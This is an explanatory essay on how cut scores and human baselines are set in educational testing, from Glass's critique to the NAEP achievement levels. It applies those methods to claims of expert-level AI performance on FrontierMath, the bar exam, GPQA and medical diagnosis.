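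Agreement rates can't show whether the graders are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this using claims with known answers. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI. Each specialist had published in the relevant field, proposed the research questions and chosen the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. Four in five of these contained an error the researchers had planted, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect.

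Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Given the mix of true and false claims, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. They probably weren't careless, since their full pay depended on passing the hidden tests. But checking a single claim can take hours, and a specialist who expected most of a report to be true would have been unprepared for so many errors.

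In later rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts and gave evidence, and the specialists decided whether the challenges were right. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement came from the agents, which found errors that the specialists had overlooked. But this is much better evidence of improved judgments than the shrinking spread in the 13-judge table, because the researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers. The organisers of an Angoff panel could similarly include a few questions that real borderline chemists had already answered, and check which judges' predictions were accurate.

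### A score above every judge's cut

Disagreement among judges about the cut score does not affect whether a candidate passes if the candidate scores above the strictest judge's cut score. In the 13-judge table, a candidate with 82% would pass under every judge's cut score in both rounds. Reporting the strictest judge's cut score alongside the average would let readers see when this is the case.

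One AI example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of the problem writers are professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

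Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* currently lists 43 problems. Two are public and don't normally count towards scores, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41. To fail Astra, a judge would have to expect a borderline expert to solve all 41. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems also range from number theory to topology, and few mathematicians do research in both. One judge might expect a borderline research mathematician to score 5% and another might expect 40%, but Astra would pass either standard, so the panel wouldn't need to resolve the disagreement.

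This reasoning holds only if the score is sound. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed seven. Before that, a mathematician with the right answers could have lost marks on faulty problems, so a very strict cut score might have been impossible to meet.

OpenAI's involvement is another possible concern, because the company paid for FrontierMath's development. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, written before the revision, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, Astra missed at most one of the remaining 13. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose developer had no such access, scored 90.2%. Access to the solutions therefore can't explain most of Astra's result.

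A near-perfect score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, because the computer checks only the final answer and doesn't require a proof. Models had solved three Tier 4 problems by the time of the launch, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they didn't fully justify. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

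A score of 40 out of 41 also cannot show how far above expert level a model is. Harder problems can, but their scores need equally careful interpretation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other systems resolved none. Mathematicians had not resolved any of the 68, so a panel would have to set a borderline expert's expected score close to zero. Astra's 3%, though far lower than 97.6%, is therefore probably also above every judge's cut.

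The result also applies only to mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical benchmarks, but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Even within mathematics, a judge might say that an expert has to recognise which problems are worth working on. That judge could accept any cut score for Tier 4 and still not call the model expert-level, because the benchmark's authors had already chosen the problems.

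## Whether any cut score is more than an arbitrary choice

GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is high enough to pass whichever judge sets the cut score, but most scores are not. A candidate who scored 65% on the Korean radiological technologists' examination would have passed under Ebel's method and failed under Angoff's. In *Standards and Criteria*, Gene Glass (1976), an educational researcher at the University of Colorado, concluded that every attempt to derive a cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He published the argument in 1978, and it started a debate that Cizek calls short and intense.

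### Glass's objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Competence is continuous. People range from having none of a skill to being excellent at it, with every degree in between.
2. Nothing in the skill itself marks one point on this range as the start of competence.
3. A cut score therefore comes from somebody's choice, and the choice rests on premises that nobody has examined.
4. A choice like that is arbitrary, so cut scores are arbitrary.

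Glass gives the example of typing. Anyone can recognise a person who can't type at all. But if a school sets the lowest speed at which someone can work as a secretary, there will be a working secretary who is slower. The school could allow a few exceptions, but then it has to choose how many. Toxicologists had a similar problem with the "minimal lethal dose" of a poison, a term which implied that one dose would kill nearly all the animals of a species and a slightly smaller one would kill none. No such dose exists, and toxicologists gave up the concept in the 1920s.

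Glass had met specialists who relied on unexamined premises, always requiring two thirds of the answers to be correct, or 70%, or 90%, whatever the questions were. But questions that test the same skill can differ widely in difficulty. Two items from a reading test both check whether a child can recognise a word spelled with "ir", yet 88% of American second-graders picked out "girl" and only 56% picked out "firm". Eight correct answers out of ten would be a low standard with words like "girl" and a high one with words like "firm".

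This criticism doesn't apply to Angoff and Ebel panels, which do look at the questions. Glass argued against panels using a study by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges set a cut score for the same 180-question certification examination by two methods. Ebel's method gave 69% and Nedelsky's gave 46%. Assuming that scores followed a bell curve around an average of 50%, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass with the first cut score and 63% with the second. The real pass rates would depend on how hard the examination was, but the gap would be just as wide on an easier examination with an average of 65% and the same spread, where the pass rates would be about 37% and 94%.

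More mathematical methods don't remove the choice either. To use the contrasting-groups formula for weighing errors, somebody has to decide how much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong fail. In another approach, researchers look for the score that leads to the best later results. James Block tried this with 91 eighth-graders learning matrix algebra. Requiring 95% on the practice test led to the best results on a later test, but requiring 85% led to the best attitudes towards algebra, so the cut score depends on how much weight to give to enjoying algebra. Glass did allow that a score would be a sensible cut if extra points above it brought no further benefit, but he expected such abrupt changes to be rare.

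Glass proposed judging only whether performance goes up or down. Most people can agree that a rise in reading scores is good, even if they can't agree on what score is good enough. Glass admitted that somebody would still have to decide how large a fall calls for action. AI developers already often use benchmarks this way. The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is informative without any cut score. But a hospital deciding whether an AI system may read scans alone needs more than evidence of improvement, because the system may have improved a great deal and still be unsafe.

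Glass accepted some arbitrary decisions, writing that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman" when a task is necessary, but worried about the disruption a badly chosen number can cause. In 1975, a Florida school district replaced its rule for placing pupils in special education, an IQ below 75, with a stricter definition that combined several cut-offs. So many pupils moved into ordinary classes, where teachers had neither the training nor the materials for them, that the district went back to the old rule after a chaotic first month.

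### The replies

James Popham gave the reply that most specialists adopted, and Block argued along similar lines. They accepted that competence is continuous and has no natural boundary, but said that a cut score set by judgment doesn't have to be capricious, and that the reasons for it can be examined. "Arbitrary" can mean "decided by judgment" or "decided on a whim", and Glass's conclusion is damaging only in the second sense. People don't suddenly become mature on their eighteenth birthday, but a legislature can give good reasons for setting the voting age at 18 instead of 8.

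It would have more trouble explaining why it chose 18 instead of 17. Good reasons can rule out absurd cut scores and still leave a wide range, and neither 46% nor 69% was obviously absurd for Andrews and Hecht's examination. In the 1980 review *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard agrees with Popham that panels can work carefully but doesn't think this refutes Glass. A good test can distinguish people well above the cut score from people well below it, but people just above and just below it are practically the same, even though one group passes and the other fails.

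Popham and others also argued that a flawed cut score is better than none. Shepard thought this depends on whether somebody has to make a pass-fail decision anyway. A licensing board must license a pharmacist or refuse, and a test with a debatable pass mark may be fairer than an interview. Someone evaluating a school's mathematics programme doesn't have to pass or fail anybody and can learn more from the full range of scores. By the same reasoning, the hospital needs a cut score for its AI system, while a researcher tracking AI progress can do without one.

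Shepard's later remark that the standard is in the judges' minds answers a different part of Glass's argument. Early researchers had treated a cut score as a quantity that exists whether or not anyone has measured it, like the height of a mountain. Richard Jaeger, as Cizek quotes him, replied that there is no right answer "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". On this view, a cut score can be wrong even if no boundary exists in nature. If a judge has a clear idea of a borderline chemist but misjudges how hard the questions are, the cut score will misrepresent that idea. The two Nottingham judges who thought borderline students would probably answer a hard question correctly made this kind of error. But the reply doesn't help if the judges have different ideas of a borderline chemist, or if people outside the panel have another.

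Under Cizek's definition of standard setting, which compares it to due process, a cut score can be legitimate without a right answer or a natural boundary, because a fair and rational procedure can give it authority. But the comparison with a court is imperfect. A fair trial is valuable partly because it tends to convict the guilty, and later evidence can show that it convicted the wrong person. If there is no fact about where competence begins, it is harder to say what a fair standard-setting procedure tends to get right. Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods can both be carried out properly and still produce cut scores 23 points apart.

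Michael Kane's answer is that a standard needs evidence, like any other interpretation of a test score. This also denies that the premises behind a cut score must go unexamined, and it says how to examine them. Kampa, Wagner and Köller, in *The standard setting process*, use a version of Kane's scheme with three kinds of evidence:

- Procedural evidence concerns how the organisers chose and trained the judges, and whether the judges understood the task and trust the result.
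- Internal evidence concerns how consistent the judgments are across judges, rounds and methods.
- External evidence compares the resulting classifications with other information about the same people, such as their grades or a second panel's decisions.

The scheme also covers consequences, meaning whether the cut score suits the decisions that people base on it.

External evidence is the most convincing of these because a panel can't produce it just by following instructions well. But Glass had already objected that if a board checks its cut score against who holds a professional licence, somebody must have set a cut score for the licence too. And unless the two tests rank people identically, some licence holders will be below any cut score the board picks.

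### Three levels on an American school test

The longest real dispute over cut scores was about the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US school test whose staff had prompted Glass to take up the question. The assessment tests samples of students in grades 4, 8 and 12 and reports results only for groups. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) describes how Congress authorised a governing board in 1988 to set policy for the test and identify achievement goals. The board decided to report, starting with the 1992 tests, how many students reached each of three levels, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced.

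The testing company ACT ran the 1992 panels, in which 60 to 62 people worked for five days. The panelists used the Angoff method for the shorter questions and another method for long written answers. They also worked from written descriptions of the levels, which was new at the time. The National Academies concluded that the procedures were well documented and in line with what specialists then knew.

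The internal evidence was worse. The panelists' cut scores varied considerably, did not consistently converge from round to round, and depended on the format and difficulty of the questions. The board's evaluators recommended more research before publication, but the board lowered the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, kept the reading ones, and published the results in 1993.

The evaluators were a panel of the National Academy of Education, a separate body, and included Robert Glaser, who had coined the term "criterion-referenced test". In *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) drew on four field studies, each with more than 1,000 students, and concluded that the levels were "set unreasonably high". They advised the board to stop using the Angoff method and to stop reporting the 1992 results by level.

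The panel had two separate complaints. The first was that the levels were too high, and the evidence for this was mostly external. For example, teachers had compared their own students' classwork with the level descriptions, and the panel had also looked at state tests, international tests and college admissions tests. The second was that the Angoff method was "fundamentally flawed", because the panel thought judges had no basis for estimating how many borderline students would answer a question correctly. Kampa and colleagues report that several specialists rejected this second criticism, and that later comparisons mostly found Angoff methods as good as the alternatives or better. Agreement between methods is a limited defence, because judges who misunderstand borderline students could make the same mistake with any method.

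Another group of 14 mathematics educators, none of whom had taken part before, sorted the test questions into Basic, Proficient and Advanced using a revised set of level descriptions. Analysts converted the results into a range of possible cut scores for each level and grade. According to the National Academies, the official cut score was outside the range in all but one comparison. This shows that experienced mathematics educators who read the descriptions would not have arrived at the official numbers. It doesn't prove that the first panel misjudged the students, because some of the mismatch may come from the new wording or the different task. The board later revised the descriptions again, and the final versions are quite different from the ones the original panels used.

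The panels came close to what Cizek's definition requires, but good procedure alone did not settle this dispute, and critics could use the panels' careful records to find the weaknesses. The idea of a standard in the judges' minds didn't settle it either, since the 14 educators seem to have had a different one in mind. Kane's approach does better because it reveals the gap in ACT's reports on the validity of the levels, which contained no comparison with any outside measure.

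Outside measures would also have been limited, because the board meant the levels to describe what students *should* know, and showing that most students fall short of an aspiration doesn't refute it. External evidence can count against the Proficient cut score only if the board says what a proficient student is supposed to be ready for. The National Academies found little official guidance on this beyond brief statements in policy documents. The board has since identified scores on the grade 12 tests, separate from the three levels, that indicate readiness for college. Researchers can check those scores against how students do in college.

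### On trial since 1994

In 1994, Congress ordered that the NAEP achievement levels be used only on a trial basis until the Commissioner for Education Statistics finds them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". The U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education § 9622* still contains this condition and requires reports to make the trial status clear. The trial has now lasted 32 years. The commissioner continued it after the National Academies evaluated the levels, according to NCES's *Scale Scores and NAEP Achievement Levels*, a page from the commissioner's own agency.

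The governing board has commissioned its own case for the levels, set out in Davidson's *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*. But new evidence may be harder to get. EdTrust's *Joint Comment on 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* mentions reports that the contract for the panel that studies the test's validity had been cancelled.

Despite their criticisms, the National Academies recommended keeping the existing cut scores and revising the descriptions to fit them, because new cut scores would have interrupted a 24-year record of results. This reverses the usual order, but it makes sense if cut scores are mainly used to show whether more students reach them than before, which is close to what Glass had proposed. Even this use has a risk, because the questions and descriptions have changed so much that the National Academies thought the meaning of the cut scores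 might have drifted.

NCES's *NAEP Achievement Levels*, updated in June 2026, warns that "Proficient" does not mean "at grade level", though people outside the testing world often read it that way. *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board* (Lesley, 2026), a children's advocate's complaint about the labels, describes a House of Representatives committee meeting three weeks after the update, at which the chairman argued that too many children can't read or do mathematics at grade level. Lesley traces his claim to the roughly two thirds of fourth-graders who fall short of Proficient in reading. Nearly every state's own standard for grade-level reading is in the range of NAEP's Basic level, and by the states' standards about two thirds of fourth-graders read at grade level.

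### A German science test

Kampa and colleagues checked one set of cut scores against every part of Kane's scheme. A German state's education ministry wanted to know how good its final-year school students were at science, and whether they were ready for science degrees. The researchers gave 3,641 students a test of 30 questions. Nine experts, six recommended by the ministry and three from science education research, met for two days and set four cut scores, which divided the students into five levels. For multiple-choice questions, the experts used the yes/no version of the Angoff method.

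The experts said they understood the task, but they didn't trust the result. When asked whether they would sign a statement recommending their own cut scores, they gave an average answer of 1.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

They had good reason to hesitate. The lowest cut score averaged 9.8 questions out of 30 in the first round and 2.5 in the second. Between the rounds, the experts had discussed one another's judgments but had not yet seen how many students would reach each level. The second-round average included only 0.7 of the 17 multiple-choice questions, fewer than most people would get by guessing. A judge who answers "no" to every hard question makes no allowance for lucky guesses. The experts agreed on the final cut scores in a third round of discussion.

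The internal evidence was also weak. The researchers measured the consistency of the judgments on a scale from 0 to 1, and had said beforehand that consistency should exceed 0.60 and improve between rounds. It fell from 0.63 to 0.48 for multiple-choice questions and stayed at 0.42 for the others. They nevertheless count this evidence in favour of the cut scores, which is hard to reconcile with their criterion.

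The external check went better. Students at higher levels tended to have more science lessons each week. The number of science lessons distinguished between neighbouring levels, except at the bottom, and was better at this than the number of mathematics lessons. But the levels were poor at predicting which students would choose science degrees. The researchers concluded that the ministry could use the levels to describe students' strengths and weaknesses in science, but should not use them to judge whether students were ready to study it at university.

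This is a sensible restriction, although both checks have problems. Choosing a degree is a poor measure of readiness for it, since a student who is excellent at physics may prefer law. Only 317 students had started a degree and reported their choice. The evidence from science lessons supports the test more than the cut scores. Students with more lessons tend to score higher, so if the experts had put a boundary two questions higher or lower, the students above it would probably still have had more lessons than those below.

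To check where a boundary should be, the ministry would need to know what happens to students at each score. Suppose that half of the students who answer 18 questions correctly go on to pass first-year chemistry, and that 80% of those who answer 24 correctly do. The ministry could then choose a cut score knowing roughly how many students it would mislead. Glass is right that it would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which it can't determine from data. But parents and universities could argue about that rate far more usefully than about whether readiness begins at 18 or 24.

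### What the professional rules require

Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Four rules in the 2014 edition apply directly to cut scores and their labels.

| Rule | What it asks of a testing body | What AI benchmark papers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.21 | Document the reasons for a cut score and the procedure behind it | Document the questions and scoring, but give no cut score |
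| 5.22 | Give judges a task that lets them use their knowledge and experience reasonably | Have experts write or review questions, but not set a standard |
| 5.23 | Where feasible and appropriate, use sound data on how scores relate to relevant outside criteria | Report scores on the benchmark and leave performance at work to later studies |
| 8.7 | Choose labels that reflect the intended meaning, and describe them precisely | Use a label such as "expert-level" without a level description |

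The rule on using outside criteria to set cut scores has become slightly weaker. The 1999 version, reprinted in NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), said that cut scores should be "established on the basis of" data on such criteria when feasible. The National Academies point out that the 2014 version says only that the data should inform cut scores. The newer wording is more realistic, since data on how students fare at each score can narrow the range of reasonable cut scores but can't determine which one to use.

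AI developers don't have to follow these rules, and a paper that only compares models has no cut score to document. The rules become relevant when a developer says that a model has reached expert level, because that claim puts the model in a category. In the claims discussed so far, developers come closest to meeting the rule on documentation. The *Nature* article on Humanity's Last Exam describes in detail how the organisers collected and reviewed the questions. That information could help a panel set a cut score, but the panel would still have to set one.

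Evidence from outside the benchmark is the most expensive requirement. Microsoft's planned hospital study is meant to provide some, but it will come after the comparison with doctors has made headlines. Whether such evidence applies to machines as it does to people is a separate question of validity.

Precise labels take almost no effort to write. Readers who know only that a system is "better than a doctor" have to guess which doctors and cases are meant, much as members of Congress have had to guess what "Proficient" means.

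## Which people the machine is compared with

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Hardly anyone disputed that it had passed, but people disagreed about which test takers it should be compared with. The same score beats about 90% of one group of candidates and only 45% of another.

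### One bar exam score, four groups of people

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has 400 points. Half are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and half are for six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 297 for the model.

The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gives no source for the top 10% figure. The most likely source is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who used a chart of results from Illinois. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) took the score as 298 and worked out where it would fall in four groups.

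**February candidates.** GPT-4 ranks at about the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart, or the 69th on written work alone, but the chart comes from the February 2019 exam. Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. The median score on the 2019 chart was about 264, and Illinois now requires 266 to pass, so a candidate could outscore half of this group and still fail.

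On the chart for July 2018 candidates, the same score is at about the 68th percentile, and the written score falls to the 48th.

**First-time candidates.** Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, and they average 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores, so Martínez assumed a bell curve and estimated its spread from New York's first-time pass rate. Martínez set the average at 287.6, twice the first-timers' multiple-choice average, because examiners scale the two halves to match. On these assumptions, GPT-4 scores at the 62nd percentile of first-timers overall and the 42nd on written work.

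**Candidates who passed.** Martínez then removed everybody below 270, the commonest pass mark. On the estimated curve, 31% of first-timers are below 270 and 62% are below GPT-4. Of every 100 first-timers, 69 therefore passed, and GPT-4 beat 31 of those:

percentile among those who passed = (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The 48% in the abstract is the article's figure for a score of 300. GPT-4 is at about the 15th percentile on written work.

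| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile is probably a little too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of the overall pass mark. But a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays, so some new lawyers passed with written scores below 135, and GPT-4 beat them too.

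Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile despite the criticism, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid pandemic, which they suspected had harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the repeat candidates. The July chart is also from before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain why GPT-4 drops 22 places between the two charts. In the main text of their final paper, Katz and colleagues compare the 297 points with the states' pass marks and give no percentile for the exam as a whole.

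The essay scores are also open to doubt because of how the essays were marked. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, compared GPT-4's answers with good answers that state bars had published. They tried to be strict, and colleagues who marked samples were at least as generous. But Martínez points out that official graders use a detailed marking scheme, train on it, and practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would be below the 5th percentile of new lawyers on written work, but it would still have passed the exam in most states, with about 19 points to spare.

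GPT-4's pass on the bar exam is a much more reliable result than its percentile, and it doesn't depend on who else took the exam. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports Martínez's view that first-time takers are generally the fairest comparison group for a percentile, but that people who passed are the right group if the claim is about lawyers.

Even people who passed are an awkward group to rank a machine against, because they had no reason to aim high. Law firms don't ask new lawyers for a score of 330. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and so don't train to run it faster. Their scores may therefore be well below what they could have achieved. They were also at the start of their careers, so the 45th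 percentile doesn't show how the machine ranks among practising lawyers.

### Why GPQA has four expert scores

One machine score on the bar exam was compared with several groups of people, whereas everyone using the science benchmark GPQA claims to compare with the same group. Specialists wrote GPQA's four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and other specialists in the same field answered them as a check. Skilled people from outside the field also tried them, with access to the web. Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions.

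Sources give the experts' accuracy as 65%, 70%, 74% or 81%. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, lists three of these figures side by side. The differences come from who answered, which questions they answered and how their mistakes were counted.

| Expert accuracy | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists in the question's field | The wider collection |
| 74% | The same specialists, leaving out mistakes that were clear in retrospect | The wider collection |
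| 81.3% | Specialists who checked the questions | Diamond |
| About 70% | Other PhDs, probably recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |

The 70% figure has the least clear origin. *FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI, credits it to GPQA's developers, but it matches none of their figures. It probably comes from OpenAI's launch of o1 in September 2024, when the company said it had recruited PhDs to answer the Diamond questions.

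The 74% figure leaves out mistakes that specialists recognised after seeing the official answer. This makes sense for checking whether the questions are sound, since a question is probably fine if a specialist who got it wrong then agrees with the official answer. But it overstates how well people perform compared with a model, because the model's errors all count, including any it would have corrected afterwards.

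The 81.3% is high partly because of how the developers chose the questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, they kept questions that the expert checkers had answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts had answered correctly. Suppose, for example, that any expert has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easier questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of 50 harder ones, for an average of 65%. Two experts answer all 100, and the developers keep only the questions that both got right, which are about 40 of the easier ones and 8 of the harder ones. The two experts' score on the remaining questions is 100% because of how the questions were selected, while a new expert would score about 82%.

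The remaining questions are easier for any expert, so the newcomer gets 82% instead of 65%. The original pair also look better than the newcomer because the developers dropped every question on which either was unlucky. The real checkers scored 81.3% on Diamond, not 100%, so some questions that a checker first got wrong must have stayed in. But the selection still favoured the checkers, which would help explain why people who played no part in it scored only about 70%.

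Evaluators sometimes mix up figures from different question sets. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* says that PhD experts get 65% on the 198 Diamond questions and skilled non-experts get 34%. But according to Vals AI, the selection rule for Diamond allowed at most one of three non-experts to have answered each question correctly. If that is right, the non-experts' average can't exceed 33.3%, so the 34% can't be a Diamond figure.

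In 2024, the choice of expert figure determined whether a model could be said to outperform experts. Vals AI gives o1 a score of 73.2%, which is above the expert scores of 65% and 70% but below those of 74% and 81.3%. The choice makes no difference for current models. On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's list with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

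The remaining differences among the top models probably don't reflect knowledge of science. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the 198 questions, or 16, may be invalid. The leading model missed nine questions, so if the estimate is right, it gave the official answer to at least seven invalid ones.

### Experts outside their own topic

The 65% expert score on GPQA is also an average rather than any one person's score. Biologists answered the biology questions, chemists the chemistry questions and physicists the physics questions. According to AI-Radar's glossary entry *GPQA*, the non-experts who got 34% also had PhDs, in neighbouring fields. A chemist who got 65% in chemistry and 34% in the other two sciences would score about 44% overall if each science supplied a third of the questions.

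By the same reasoning, a lone specialist would score at most about 49% on Diamond, with 81.3% in their own science and 33.3% in each of the other two. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored about 50%, which would have matched such a person. Models did not beat a separate specialist in each science until 2025, when o3 scored 84%. Either result could be announced as the moment a model reached PhD level, but they are about a year apart.

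The gap between insiders and outsiders is wider after correcting for guesses. On a four-option test, someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest blindly gets 34%, while someone who knows 53% gets 65%. But these questions exaggerate how narrow scientists' knowledge is, because the question writers were trying to stump clever outsiders with a search engine. A chemist would presumably do much better on an ordinary university physics exam.

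Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) encountered the same narrowness on a smaller scale when they built *SFBench*, a materials science benchmark. They recruited ten specialists in four areas: lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, thin-film semiconductors and a family of superconductors. The specialists wrote claims about materials and rated each one's feasibility from −2 to +2. A second specialist in the same area then rated each claim independently.

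The researchers had expected that a superconductor specialist couldn't judge claims about alloys. But specialists within one area often couldn't judge each other's claims with confidence either, because people wrote about the narrow topics they knew best. The researchers therefore had to ask for claims that a colleague in the same area could reasonably assess. Even then, agreement between the two ratings was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.74 after the claim writers clarified disputed claims and reconsidered their own ratings.

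Costello and colleagues conclude that human experts are often very accurate within a narrow topic and only moderately accurate outside it, while AI systems could perform more steadily across many topics. They observed this while building the benchmark and did not measure it, but it fits the GPQA figures. It means a broad benchmark favours a machine over any one person, and the advantage grows with every subject the developers add. A model that was slightly worse than the right specialist on every question could still beat each of those specialists on the whole test by a wide margin.

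### Generalists, specialists and teams in medicine

Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO is the most prominent current case. It compared the system with generalist physicians, as the headline of Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) makes clear. On very hard cases, the system scored 83% and physicians with reference materials scored 36%. 박 also reports a second test, based on admissions to US emergency departments, in which the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

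The emergency cases are the better comparison because they are closer to what generalists see. On those cases, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 33. A generalist who met one of the hard cases would normally refer the patient, which is good medicine but doesn't count as a correct diagnosis.

Microsoft has already improved its baseline once. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* described an earlier version of the work, in which the best system solved 85.5% of the hard cases and the comparison group, 21 practising physicians from the US and the UK, solved about 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, and that 21 was too small a sample.

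The objection about textbooks was a good one, because looking things up raised physicians' accuracy by more than half in the 2026 study. The sample size matters less. If individual physicians' scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the average of 21 would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, and the gap was 65 points. Testing more generalists would have made the figure for generalists more precise, but it wouldn't have shown what a specialist or a group of colleagues can do.

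Adding specialists to the comparison is difficult because their score depends on how cases are assigned. Suppose that the cases divide equally among ten specialties, with one specialist for each, and that every specialist solves 75% of cases in their own specialty and 30% of the rest. A specialist who tries every case would solve 34.5%, slightly worse than Microsoft's generalists with their textbooks. If each case goes to the right specialist, the ten together would solve 75%. Either figure is a legitimate specialist baseline, but the higher one assumes that somebody already knows which specialist the patient needs, which can be a large part of the diagnosis in a hard case.

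What a team would add depends on whether its members fail on the same cases. If four generalists each had a 36% chance of solving any given case, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them solved it would be:

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ ≈ 83%

This happens to equal MAI-DxO's score. It is an upper limit, because the other three would have to recognise the right answer, and because doctors with similar training tend to find the same cases baffling. If half the cases were too hard for every generalist and each generalist solved 72% of the other half, the individual average would still be 36%, but four of them together would solve at most 50%. The published averages fit both scenarios, so only a test with real teams could show how well four generalists do together.

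MAI-DxO is a panel of models, but the study compares it with physicians working alone. This doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants to know what it would be buying, since it would buy the whole panel. But the result can't show that one model reasons better than one physician, and a panel of physicians would be the fairest comparison.

### What a human baseline has to record

These cases aren't unusual. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure the difference between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance depend on them.

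*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology. For human baselines, it recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with these criteria. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but not consistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

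Recruitment comes first because it determines which people the machine is compared with. The results for Illinois's February bar exam cover everyone who took it, but those candidates are too weak a group to represent future lawyers. Volunteers can be too strong a group if the people who offer to take a hard test are those who expect to do well.

Human scores also depend on incentives, which are easy to overlook. Bar candidates work hard to reach a passing score of 270 but have little reason to go further, and a paid participant may have no reason to try hard. Either way, the human score is lower than it could be. A bonus for each correct answer would help, provided the developer reports it.

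Time limits can affect people's scores as much as knowledge does. The bar exam allows one minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question, according to Katz and colleagues. That limit is part of the test for a lawyer, but a claim about whether people or machines know more law would need a human baseline measured without it.

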